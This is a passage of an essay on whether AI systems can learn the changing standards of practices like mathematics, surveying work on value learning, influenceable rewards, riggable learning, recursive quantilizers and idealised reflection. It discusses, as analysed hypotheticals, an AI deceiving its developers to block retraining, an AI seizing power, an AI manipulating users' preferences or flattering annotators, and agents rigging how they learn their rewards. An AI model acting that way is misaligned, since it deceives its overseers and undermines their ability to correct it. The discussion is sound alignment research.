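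Citations are a rough guide to quality, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few at first. They trained on pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. This sensibly reduces noise, but it excludes close comparisons, which are the ones a standard is most likely to leave open.

Models do much worse when they have to rate a paper on its own rather than compare it with another. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned published articles into short pitches with the methods, results, authors and journal removed. The task was to identify which of four journal tiers had published each article, so random guessing would score 25%. On 120 pitches in management research, eleven leading models averaged 31.1%. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members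 was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Four models that Gong and colleagues trained on several thousand past articles and their tiers scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. In the other seven social sciences, the best of the trained models in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

These figures don't show that the trained models have better taste than editors. The editors saw only part of each paper and had no training on the tiers, and journals can reject a good idea because of a poor study. The editors agreed on a pitch's exact tier hardly more often than chance would predict, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better. The leading models showed a similar pattern. When Gong and colleagues gave them two pitches to compare, three of them chose correctly between 74% and 79% of the time. People and models can both recognise better work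 more easily than they can say where the boundaries between tiers lie.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) used 300 papers from six disciplines to test ten leading models that had no special training. Four of them, including Claude Fable 5, scored roughly 20 to 33 without tools. A structured set of tools raised their scores to between 47 and 52, still only a D on the benchmark's scale.

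Gong and colleagues took all their test articles from after June 2025 and also checked how well older training data worked. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new articles, while the same kind of model trained on recent data scored 58.3%. The older model rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. Gong and colleagues explain that journals had become harder to get into as submissions grew, while the signs of good work had stayed much the same. The older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the difference.

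If their explanation is right, the model had learned an outdated threshold, but management researchers may not have changed their minds about what makes research good. A better test of the critics' argument would use a period when practitioners did revise a standard. Researchers could train a model on mathematicians' verdicts from before computer-assisted proofs were widely accepted, then see whether it predicts their later verdicts.

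## Could an AI learn how the standards change?

The AI in the six-choice example assumed that the mathematician's standard never changed. A designer can fix this by adding hypotheses in which it changes, such as "elegance for three papers, then strength", which fits her choices about ten times as well as indifference does. The model is still fixed, because its rule for how her standard changes stays the same, but it no longer treats half her papers as mistakes.

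Part of that tenfold advantage comes from hindsight, because the hypothesis specifies when her standard changed. An AI that doesn't know the date has to consider ten possible changes, since her standard could change in either direction after any of the first five papers. If the AI considers all ten equally likely, they give her choices an average probability of about 0.031, only twice what indifference gives. But more data now helps. After thirty elegant papers and thirty strong ones, if the AI again treats all possible changes as equally likely, her choices are more than a hundred million times as probable under a change as under indifference.

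So an AI can learn that a standard has changed, and roughly when. Predicting the next change is harder. Suppose one hypothesis is that the mathematician has switched from elegance to strength for good, and another is that she switches back and forth every three papers. Both fit her six choices equally well. For the seventh paper, the first hypothesis gives a 73% chance of a strong theorem and the second a 73% chance of an elegant proof. Neither hypothesis implies anything about which standard would be an improvement. Mathematicians might drop a standard because someone gave them a better argument, or because a funder paid them to, and a record of their choices could look the same in both cases.

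### Learning from past centuries

An AI that studied many changes in standards might find a pattern in them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built an early test of this idea from historical texts. They worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems trained on today's opinions reinforce those opinions and block moral progress of the kind that ended slavery. They want AI systems to learn how such progress works and help it continue.

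Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on that century's texts. The eighteen models stand in for the people of their time. To measure a model's values, the researchers asked it 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and turned its answers into scores on 19 dimensions.

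The AI under test moves through history one century at a time, questioning each century's stand-in. It faces three challenges. In PG-Follow, it has to match the values of the current century. In PG-Predict, it has to match those of later centuries before it reaches them. In PG-Coevolve, its outputs also help train the next century's stand-in, so it can alter the history it is learning from. The score then depends on how the altered humans compare with the real ones.

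PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve use a "measure of progress" that gives more weight to later centuries. For each century, the scorer finds the model's closest match with that century or any later one, then adds up the results. With only three centuries, a model that matched one perfectly and the others not at all would score 1 if it matched the first, 2 for the second and 3 for the third.

This rule assumes that later values are better. That is reasonable for changing views on slavery, but other changes are more disputable. In the texts that Qiu and colleagues collected, religious themes peak in the sixteenth century and fall sharply after the seventeenth. To the extent that the 19 dimensions reflect this fall, an AI earns points for predicting it, whether or not it was an improvement. If MacIntyre is right that practices can decline for a time, an AI could do well on this test by learning to predict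 decline and then helping it along.

The stand-ins also may not resemble their centuries. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and more than two-thirds of the historical collection, by length, comes from a legal archive. Nine centuries also provide only eight transitions to learn from. Qiu and colleagues take their first algorithms as evidence that the problem is tractable. If they are right, the tractable problem is forecasting how values change. An AI would need such forecasts to keep up with a practice, but they don't establish where the practice should go.

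### Whose standard should judge a change?

PG-Coevolve allows for a second difficulty, which is that an AI can influence the standards it is trying to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses it formally. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell, the advocate of machines that learn human preferences. In the paper's model, θ stands for a person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how she evaluates what the AI does. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. In the assistance game θ was constant, but here it can change, including through the AI's actions.

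In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown the theories and 10 to the AI doing nothing. Seeing the theories makes him a believer, and he then assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to the AI doing nothing. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the AI has three steps. One option is to judge each step by the standard Bob has at that moment, and maximise the total:

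R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂),

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the AI's actions. If it shows Bob conspiracy theories throughout, it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it leaves him alone, it gets 30. So it converts him, although he objects at the start.

If the AI judges all three steps by Bob's final standard, converting him is worth 300 and not converting him is worth 30. It would convert him even if it had only one step. If it judges all three steps by his initial standard, it leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a believer, his initial standard would lead the AI to feed him conspiracy theories forever, and to convert him again if he lost interest. The initial standard can also lead the AI to change someone in a way he will dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one.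 An AI that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Whose standard judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
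| Initial | The person's at the start | It can lock a standard in |
| Natural shifts | The ones she would probably have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how her standards develop | It may permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once |
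| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one that is |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one she could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Some existing systems resemble these objectives. A recommender that maximises clicks over time is close to the real-time objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is close to the final one, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, so a language model can gain by flattering them or hiding information. Limiting how far ahead an AI plans is only a partial remedy. It protects Bob, because converting him brings no reward until the third step. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead can account for readers' later loss of trust.

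In a second example with the same numbers, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge then, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her the next time she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. But the two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no objective that depends only on this structure can favor one and rule out the other.

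MacIntyre's seven-year-old is in Diana's position. The child has no wish to learn chess, and the adult who offers candy hopes to create that wish. To distinguish this case from Bob's, we have to know something about what is good in chess. But an AI that is still learning the standards of a practice may not yet know what is good in it.

A defender of fixed functions could reply that the designer should make θ part of the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues answer that this function must still specify how much weight each θ gets. If it always uses the current θ, it is equivalent to the real-time objective, and the AI converts Bob. Otherwise, the designer has to specify another rule. Given enough memory, an ordinary reward function can score whole histories by any rule the designer picks, but this doesn't help the designer decide which rule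 to use.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues picked the numbers. But the problem arises even when they assume that the AI knows every reward function a person could come to have and how each action would affect her. It is therefore a problem about what should guide the AI, and better estimation won't solve it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do so.

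Unlike Bob in this model, participants in a practice have views about *how* its standards should change. Grietzer's scientists, for example, object to colleagues who spread true beliefs through bribery. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such views only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the transition from one standard to another. This would be an improvement, since an AI could then learn that mathematicians accept changes that result from argument and reject those that result from flattery. But participants can also revise their views about which influences are legitimate, and the AI might influence those views too.

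### Learning a standard while acting on it

An AI can corrupt what it learns without changing anyone's mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In the paper's running example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. Banking offers easier rewards. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can secure those rewards by asking its mother first.

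A learning process is called riggable if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A stronger requirement than not being riggable is being uninfluenceable, which means that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent only discovers those facts. For instance, if both parents are certain to agree, asking either of them just reveals the answer.

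Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid, where a robot earns 10 as a banker for reaching some money or 1 as a doctor for reaching a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 per move. In one version, the robot knows that both parents would say "doctor", but the learning rule gives it an even mixture of the two reward functions until it asks. It therefore avoids its parents and takes the money, for a nominal reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the doctor's standard, it has earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. In another version, the robot knows that its mother will say "banker" but still walks over to ask her, because the learning rule counts banking as correct only once she answers. The trip reduces its reward from 9.9 to 9.5.

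Preventing the agent from shifting the average is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and aims to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the aims without swapping the sides. Each aim still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap them, because it is much easier to lose deliberately than to win.

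Their remedy uses a counterfactual. An AI told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now could write one itself. Writing its own gains the AI nothing if it must instead maximise the function someone *would have* written had nobody switched the AI on. A designer could similarly tell an AI to follow the standards that mathematicians would have developed without it.

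This protects the standard from the AI but limits what the AI can learn about an open-ended practice. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture raised a question about proof that mathematicians would not have had to answer without computers. A designer could not have settled it by asking how mathematicians would have judged the proof in a world without computers, because the proof would not have existed there. An AI that contributes new kinds of mathematics will raise similar questions, and a history without the AI may not contain the answers.

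Armstrong and colleagues also say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. But participants in an open-ended practice expect to revise both its standards and how newcomers learn them. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

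### Learning at every level

All these proposals fix a rule for how standards change, whose standard counts or which counterfactual to consult. If the AI learns that rule from people, the same problem arises one level up, as it did with the prior. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes letting the AI learn at all levels at once instead of looking for a level at which designers can get the rule exactly right.

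An AI that helps edit a mathematics journal might learn at several levels. At the lowest level, it learns which papers are good. Above that, it learns what makes papers good, then how to learn this from referees' reports, then how to tell whether a way of learning from reports is sound. People can comment on only a few of these levels, so the AI has to apply what it learns at one level to others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is a useful starting point at nearly every level.

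Demski also wants people to be able to give feedback on how the AI reached an answer, called process-level feedback, as well as on the answer itself. For example, an editor could tell the AI not to judge proofs by the author's fame, even if its verdicts happened to be right. Demski wants every part that can change the AI's behaviour to be open to such feedback. An obvious design, in which a supervising part receives the feedback and corrects the rest, doesn't achieve this because, as *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out, nobody could correct the supervisor in the same way.

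Standard Bayesian learning handles such feedback badly. Suppose an AI assigns 40% probability to the hypothesis that good papers are those with many citations, 40% to citations plus downloads, and 20% to the quality of the argument. An editor rules out the first hypothesis because popularity is the wrong kind of reason. When the AI rescales the other two to add up to 100%, the second rises to 67%, although the editor's objection applies to it as well. The AI needs to learn from the editor what *sort* of hypothesis is bad. It could use its hypotheses to evaluate one another, but then its trust in a hypothesis may depend on how much it already trusts that same hypothesis. Demski says it is quite unclear how to update such a system on new evidence.

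### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketches a design built from quantilizers to show that his requirements are not impossible to meet. A quantilizer is an AI that optimises only mildly because its value function may be wrong. It needs a value function that ranks possible outputs, a "safe distribution" of outputs that are rarely catastrophic, and a cut-off. If the cut-off is 1%, it picks at random from the top 1% of the safe distribution. Suppose one output in 10,000 in the safe distribution is catastrophic. Even if all the catastrophes are in the top 1%, the chance of picking one is 0.0001/0.01, or 1%.

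Demski's design also uses this procedure to choose the value function, safe distribution and cut-off, so it works a little like a journal whose editors choose their successors.

1. People supply a starting distribution of candidates. Each candidate includes an answer to the task, a value function, a safe distribution of further candidates and a cut-off.
2. The system draws three candidates at random. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the cut-off from the third.
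3. It uses these to quantilize, which produces a new candidate.
4. It repeats the process with new candidates as inputs until another round no longer changes the distribution. The user then takes the answer from a candidate drawn from this stable distribution.

People can object to an answer, to a value function or to the way candidates choose value functions. In each case, the system becomes less confident in the starting distributions that led to the fault, so one procedure replaces an infinite series of learning rules.

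Demski names two serious flaws in this first version. First, the system translates each piece of feedback into an update only once, so it can't later reinterpret what someone meant. Second, harmful candidates in the starting distribution could select innocent-looking successors that contain subtle bugs, then disappear before anyone examines the result.

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski revises the design so that the candidates are systems that can answer any question, including what a good value function would be. The first round takes all human feedback literally. Later rounds use the surviving systems' better understanding of what people meant. When people give new feedback, the ideal version starts again from the first round, so no system can become so sure of its own interpretation that it stops responding to feedback. Restarting each time would take far too much computing power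 in practice, and Demski accepts that a version that needs less might stop responding to feedback.

The revised design uses a quantilizer to limit risk, but repeated rounds can remove the limit. In the example above, one round raises the maximum risk from 0.01% to 1%, and a second round with the same cut-off would raise it to 100%. A single bad value function, picked by chance, can also affect every later choice. Demski suggests that each round might get better at recognising catastrophes, so that the total risk stays small, but he doesn't know how to show this.

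He also worries that many value systems are as coherent as the one we want, and he expects that each would count as good by its own standards if the process ended there. Editors who prize elegance might appoint successors who share that taste, and so might editors who prize strength. Both boards would be stable, but that wouldn't show which has the better standard. When competent participants in an open-ended practice could settle a question in different ways, a process that runs until nothing changes will still end with one answer, perhaps because of small differences in the starting distribution. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

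### Shah's doubt

Rohin Shah, in the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, doubts that an AI needs to learn at every level. He asks why it should accept feedback at high levels if people never give any there. Demski replies that what a system learns at lower levels can also apply at higher ones. For example, a system that learns that people judge more harshly just before lunch can treat their other judgments from that time with caution, including judgments about how to learn.

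Shah's stronger point is that a crude training method can produce a sophisticated learner. Developers can train a language model on comparisons using the Boltzmann model, an inaccurate model of people, and it may still learn to work out what people mean by their instructions. It could then apply this skill at all levels, much as human brains do. This is plausible, and it means a fixed rule in the training method need not limit the standards the AI can understand. But Shah accepts that developers would still have to check whether the AI had learned the intended concept.

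Demski and Shah also disagree about how much a method has to achieve. Demski wants one that works however capable the AI becomes. Shah would settle for methods that let people notice a failure, fix it and carry on. He suggests a list of situations in which the AI may act, which people could extend over time, and a safe default everywhere else. Demski worries that a system only slightly more intelligent than any human could gradually shift people's values, or steer research on AI alignment, without anyone noticing a failure.

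Shah's approach doesn't require a finished theory of how standards change, which is an advantage for an AI in an open-ended practice. Mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs in a similar way, adding rules about code and data as they gained experience. But they could do this only because their judgment didn't depend on the computers whose work they were assessing. If an AI has also influenced what mathematicians count as a good proof, they may extend the list when they shouldn't.

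## Could an AI aim at the standards practitioners would reach after full reflection?

Instead of following today's standards, or predicting next year's, an AI could aim at the standards people would hold once they had learned and thought enough. *Indirect decision theory*, a short essay on what to ask of a powerful AI, puts the idea as a definition:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

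The essay's author doesn't know this function and doubts that it has a simple specification. But the definition may still pick one out, much as "the trillionth prime" picks out a number for people who have never calculated it.

The proposal that an AI aim at these reflective standards is the most serious reply to the argument against a finished utility function, because it doesn't require today's standard of mathematics to settle every question. The standard may develop for centuries while its end point stays the same, and an AI could start estimating that end point now. The reply fails if equally competent ways of continuing a practice lead to different standards.

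### Extrapolating people and assembling preferences

The best-known version of the proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the objective for an extremely powerful AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would respect his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants, as distinct from what he chooses. For humanity, the AI would work out what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, had become more like the people we hope to be, and "had grown up farther together".

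The condition about growing up together matters for practices because people work out standards with one another. Yudkowsky says that the AI has to model how people would influence one another, rather than extrapolate each person as if she decided alone. It may leave out influences that they would not want it to include.

Yudkowsky also describes three measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" is how random or unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much a person's wishes defeat each other, as when she wouldn't want a banana if she had one but would complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. He calls these measures ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

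Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding the right values instead of the values themselves. In Christiano's version, a simulated person deliberates for a very long time in a favourable virtual environment, and what she then writes down defines the AI's utility function. The simulation would take far too much computation for the AI to run, so the AI has to reason about what she would write. Christiano claims only that this goal does not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the AI control problem.

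Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, takes a more direct approach. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he locates preferences in the small mental models people use to compare options. Someone planning to see a film may prefer to bring a friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because her model contains little beyond the film, herself and the friend. The AI collects many partial preferences, weights them by how strongly she holds them, and combines them into one utility function. By default, it adds up her preferences about the world. It is more cautious in combining her preferences about what kind of person to be, so that she doesn't lose too much on any of them. Her views about her own preferences can change the weights or override these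 defaults. If our mathematician is impressed by famous authors but wishes she weren't, the AI would give fame less weight.

Armstrong does not aim for the end point of reflection. A person is in reflective equilibrium when her preferences agree with one another and with her views about them, and he points out that someone with almost no preferences already meets this condition. Pushing people towards equilibrium risks making their values too simple. He distrusts convergence for a similar reason. A process that leads very different minds to the same values has probably discarded much of what made them different. This is awkward for anyone who treats convergence as a sign that reflection is working. For example, editors who reject every new kind of proof will reach the same verdicts whatever order they consider the proofs in, but this consistency is no reason to adopt their rule.

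He wants a single utility function mainly for its stability, since people's values might otherwise drift in directions nobody can control. Applied to an open-ended practice, such a function would preserve the present standard, along with people's current views on how to revise it.

Armstrong thinks that values which conflict, change or can be manipulated are relatively easy to deal with, and that underdefined values are harder. In his example, voters elect a leader who then begins to govern in an authoritarian way. People believe they should resist tyranny, but also put up with bad elected governments and oppose them democratically. The new government has features of both, and people who have never considered such a case don't yet have a preference about it. Armstrong would therefore avoid futures so exotic that our moral categories no longer fit them. But participants in an open-ended practice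 keep producing cases that don't fit their categories.

### When the order of cases matters

Courts often decide a new case by comparing it with earlier ones, and the editors of a mathematics journal could do the same. Suppose they place different kinds of proof on a line from 0 to 1. A short proof that any mathematician can check by hand is at 0, and everyone accepts it. A computer's bare announcement that a theorem is true is at 1, and everyone rejects it. The editors then receive two papers that rely partly on computers, one at 0.4 and one at 0.6. They treat each new paper as they treated the nearest earlier case.

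| Order | First verdict | Second verdict | They will accept the next paper if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.6 | Accept 0.4, which is closer to 0 than to 1 | Accept 0.6, which is closer to 0.4 than to 1 | below 0.8 |
| 0.6, then 0.4 | Reject 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0 | Reject 0.4, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0 | below 0.2 |

The editors accept both papers in one order and reject both in the other, even though they follow the same reasonable rule at every step and may know everything about both papers. The order also determines whether they accept the next paper if it falls between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of the line.

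Thinking for longer may not help. If editors who accepted both papers reconsider either one, they will confirm their verdict, because its nearest neighbour is the other paper, which they also accepted. Editors who rejected both will confirm theirs for the same reason. Accepting the paper at 0.4 and rejecting the one at 0.6 would be an unstable compromise. Whichever paper the editors reconsider first, its nearest neighbour has the opposite verdict, so they will reverse their decision and treat the two papers alike.

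A defender can fairly reply that reflective editors would not follow such a crude rule. If they learned that their verdicts depended on which paper arrived first, they might judge both papers only by the original cases at 0 and 1. They would then reach the compromise in either order. This is an improvement if the order was accidental. But mathematicians build on what they accept. Ten years after accepting the paper at 0.4, they might have used its methods to prove other results and trained students in them. That would give them a new reason to accept similar work, and editors who consult only the original cases would have to ignore that reason.

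Scientific concepts can also develop in more than one direction. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, covers his later work on how an AI could sensibly extend a concept to unfamiliar situations, such as extending the concept of mass after learning that special relativity is true. Newton's concept of mass has at least two successors in relativity: rest mass, which is the same at any speed, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The two are almost identical at everyday speeds. Physicists now mostly use "mass" to mean rest mass, but nothing in Newton's use of the word required this.

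Yudkowsky accepts that reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could write one. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred's life could unfold in several ways from the same starting point, the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs.

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the hypothesis behind the proposal: for any given person, there is some utility function V to which her values would converge if she had suitable time and resources for reflection. This could mean that each suitable way of reflecting leads to some function. The editors meet that condition, because their verdicts settle in either order. A defender needs the stronger claim that all suitable ways lead to the *same* function. Christiano's full specification of the simulation doesn't establish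 this. It makes his utility function definite, because the simulation has only one output, but a simulation in which the person took up her questions in a different order would be just as definite and might have a different output.

### Averaging, changing the procedure and waiting

If there are several end points, an AI could average over them. Suppose the two orders are equally likely, and a verdict on a paper scores 1 under an end point that agrees with it and 0 under one that doesn't. Accepting both papers, rejecting both, and accepting one while rejecting the other all average 1 point in total, although neither end point supports the mixed verdict. A designer could exclude mixed verdicts by scoring the two papers as a pair. The AI would still be indifferent between accepting both and rejecting both, so a trivial advantage, such as a shorter reply to the author, would decide between them.

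The average also depends on which cases the designer includes. Suppose the editors will receive a third paper, at 0.25. They now reject the paper at 0.6 only if it comes first, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Its chance of acceptance rises from one half to two thirds, although the paper is unchanged. Nobody has a complete list of the cases a practice will face. Some orders are also more likely than others, and some are impossible because mathematicians develop certain kinds of proof only after accepting others.

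*Combining individual preference utility functions* raises another difficulty, which affects the similar plan of adding up different people's utilities weighted by intensity. Many people have preferences about how *others* behave, such as wanting to spread a religion. The communities at different end points could also have preferences about one another, and weighting by intensity would favour whichever path produced the most zealous mathematicians.

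Perhaps people should reflect on the procedure as well. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, since the AI is to extrapolate people's volition in the way they would wish and may rewrite or replace its procedure accordingly. If mathematicians would abandon the nearest-case rule on reflection, the AI would abandon it too. This could remove many crude errors. But reflection has to start with some procedure, and people can use a procedure to justify that same procedure. Editors who follow precedent can point out that the journal has always done so, while those who return to the original cases can say that the founders intended this.

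Yudkowsky's own procedure also has an order. *CEV* argues that the further an AI extrapolates people, the harder it becomes to make their wishes cohere, and suggests finding humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolating that. Extrapolating people first could easily give a different result, and the people each order produces might approve of the order that produced them.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds problems of circularity and indeterminacy in the view that idealised reflection sets the standard for what a person should value. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, reflection can't provide a uniquely authoritative standard. People can still choose how much authority to give the results of different procedures. In a practice, practitioners would therefore also have to choose the procedure. Armstrong avoids the circularity with defaults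 that guarantee an answer, but these defaults determine the outcome wherever a person has no strong view about the procedure.

An AI could also act only where the end points agree. In the example with two papers, it would accept anything below 0.2, reject anything above 0.8 and leave the rest to mathematicians. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave options open and wait for them. He also thinks it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose our distant descendants will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Similarly, an AI might protect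 the archives of an unfashionable branch of mathematics without pushing anyone to work in it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

This is the most attractive of the three answers, but an editor who postpones a decision has in effect rejected the paper for now, and its author may need a job. The area of agreement also depends on which paths count. Editors who begin by rejecting the paper at 0.6 will go on to reject papers at 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15 if they arrive in that order, because each is closer to the last rejection than to 0. A long enough series could lead them to reject anything short of 0, and a series from the other end could lead them to accept anything short of 1. If every path counts, the end points agree only on the two original cases. Most mathematicians would dismiss such a series as bad reasoning. The designer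 would have to dismiss it too, and would need a view about which ways of continuing a practice are competent.

Having the AI wait also means accepting much of the critics' case, because an AI that leaves the middle of the line open isn't acting on a function that ranks every option. In the discussion under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a reader asks whether an AI could treat what it learns as "interim" values, which people hold while still working out what they really value. The essay's author thinks that uncertainty about the function, plus an allowance for systematic human mistakes, might be enough. But he agrees that the problem looks hard, and leans towards thinking that explicitly maximising expected utility is the wrong framework.

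### Would a simulated ending count?

If the AI waits for mathematicians to decide, it gives their actual decision more authority than the decisions they might have made. On Grietzer's view it should, because the actual succession of norms partly defines where a practice ends up. An AI that works out where mathematicians would end up therefore has only a forecast, and even a perfect forecast lacks the authority of their actual decision.

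In The Gradient, Grietzer concedes that this may not deter an optimiser with godlike powers, which could simulate a civilisation's whole course. A distinction in his notes helps show how much he has to concede. He claims that excellent participation is the best way to shape both the work people do in a practice and their judgments about what is good in it. He says the claim about work is mainly causal. An AI with enough foresight might therefore find a more effective method, such as steering mathematicians towards certain theorems without their noticing. He says the claim about judgments is true mainly by definition. Foresight wouldn't change that, because an AI can predict a judgment that no one in the practice has made.

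Now suppose the simulation is detailed enough to contain real mathematicians, who argue, referee papers and change their minds. They attempt excellent work, and others take it up or ignore it, which seems to be all that Grietzer's account requires. It would be arbitrary to deny that their standards are genuine just because a computer is running the simulation. So Grietzer's objection works against an AI that only forecasts where a practice would end up, but it doesn't show that a simulated practice can't have norms of its own.

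It is less clear that those norms would bind anyone outside the simulation. Suppose the AI runs a thousand simulations that all start with mathematics as it is today, and 600 of the communities come to accept the paper at 0.6 while 400 reject it. Each community has its own standard, as American and British English do. The mathematicians outside have not settled the question, and the majority of simulated communities doesn't settle it for them, any more than "gotten" becomes correct in Britain because more people say it than "got".

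If all thousand communities agreed, the mathematicians outside would very probably reach the same verdict. The AI would have little reason to ignore that verdict just because they had not reached it themselves yet. Grietzer's objection to simulated endings is therefore strongest when a practice could develop in more than one way. He allows for this possibility in another note, where he says we should in principle worry that more than one property might meet his conditions for mathematical excellence.

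These simulations would also raise moral problems. If the simulated mathematicians were real people, the AI would be creating whole communities to settle what counts as a proof, and would have to decide what to do with them afterwards. Even unanimous communities might reach a standard that nobody outside could understand. Yudkowsky would then give their positive recommendations little weight, because of their distance from what people outside understand. The AI could reduce that distance by passing on the communities' proofs and arguments, which mathematicians outside could judge as they would any other work.

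## How could an AI take part in a practice without maximising a learned utility function?

An AI that gives mathematicians its proofs and lets them judge the proofs does much of what a human mathematician does. Peli Grietzer thinks AI systems should act this way in general, and his essay in The Gradient sums up the idea as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a person who cares about honesty encourages it by honest means. An AI that only maximised the total amount of honesty could lie whenever doing so would lead to enough honesty later.

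### A rule with two terms

Grietzer turns the slogan into a rule for choosing acts. Each possible act gets a rating for how honest it is, and the AI adds two numbers. The first depends on the rating of the act itself, and the second on how honest the AI expects its own later acts to be if it performs this one. Both numbers have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower. Grietzer gives no formula, but a simple one that fits his description is

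score = x + 0.3(1 − exp(−X/10)).

Here x is the honesty of the act, from 0 to 1, and X is the total honesty the AI expects from all its later acts. The second term is 0 when X is 0 and rises towards 0.3 as X grows, but never exceeds 0.3.

Suppose an AI research assistant learns that its developers plan to retrain it, and believes the retraining will make it less honest. It could object openly. It could leave a minor caveat out of today's report and use the time saved to set up a public log of its errors, which would help keep it honest in future. Or it could deceive the developers about its behaviour so that they cancel the retraining.

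| Act | x | X | Score | Total honesty (x + X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object openly | 0.9 | 10 | 1.09 | 10.9 |
| Omit a caveat, set up the log | 0.85 | 30 | 1.14 | 30.85 |
| Deceive the developers | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 1,000.1 |

A maximiser of total honesty deceives the developers. An AI that follows the two-term rule sets up the log, because the small loss of honesty today brings a large enough gain later. The deception scores almost the maximum of 0.3 on the second term, but that is too little to make up for its x of 0.1. An act needs an x of at least 0.79 to beat the open objection, however much honesty it leads to.

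Grietzer wants the same structure for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In an earlier note, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, he points out that an AI trying to maximise its lifetime corrigibility would have a reason to seize power, since people might otherwise make it less corrigible. Under the two-term rule, fighting off its developers would score very badly as a present act, and no amount of later obedience could make up for that.

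The rule does not forbid lying. If the assistant's most honest option were an evasive answer with an x of 0.35 and no effect on its later honesty, the rule would favour the deception, 0.40 to 0.35. A designer could add an absolute ban, but Grietzer shares a common suspicion that an advanced AI would find ways around it.

How the AI treats risky acts depends on how the second limit is applied. Grietzer applies it to the *expected* total, so a 1% chance of X = 1,000, with X = 0 otherwise, counts the same as a certain X of 10 and adds 0.19 to the score. If the AI instead calculated the second term for each possible total and then averaged the results, the same gamble would add only 0.003. Averaging afterwards seems safer because it gives the AI less reason to gamble on unlikely but enormous gains.

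### When good acts lead to more good acts

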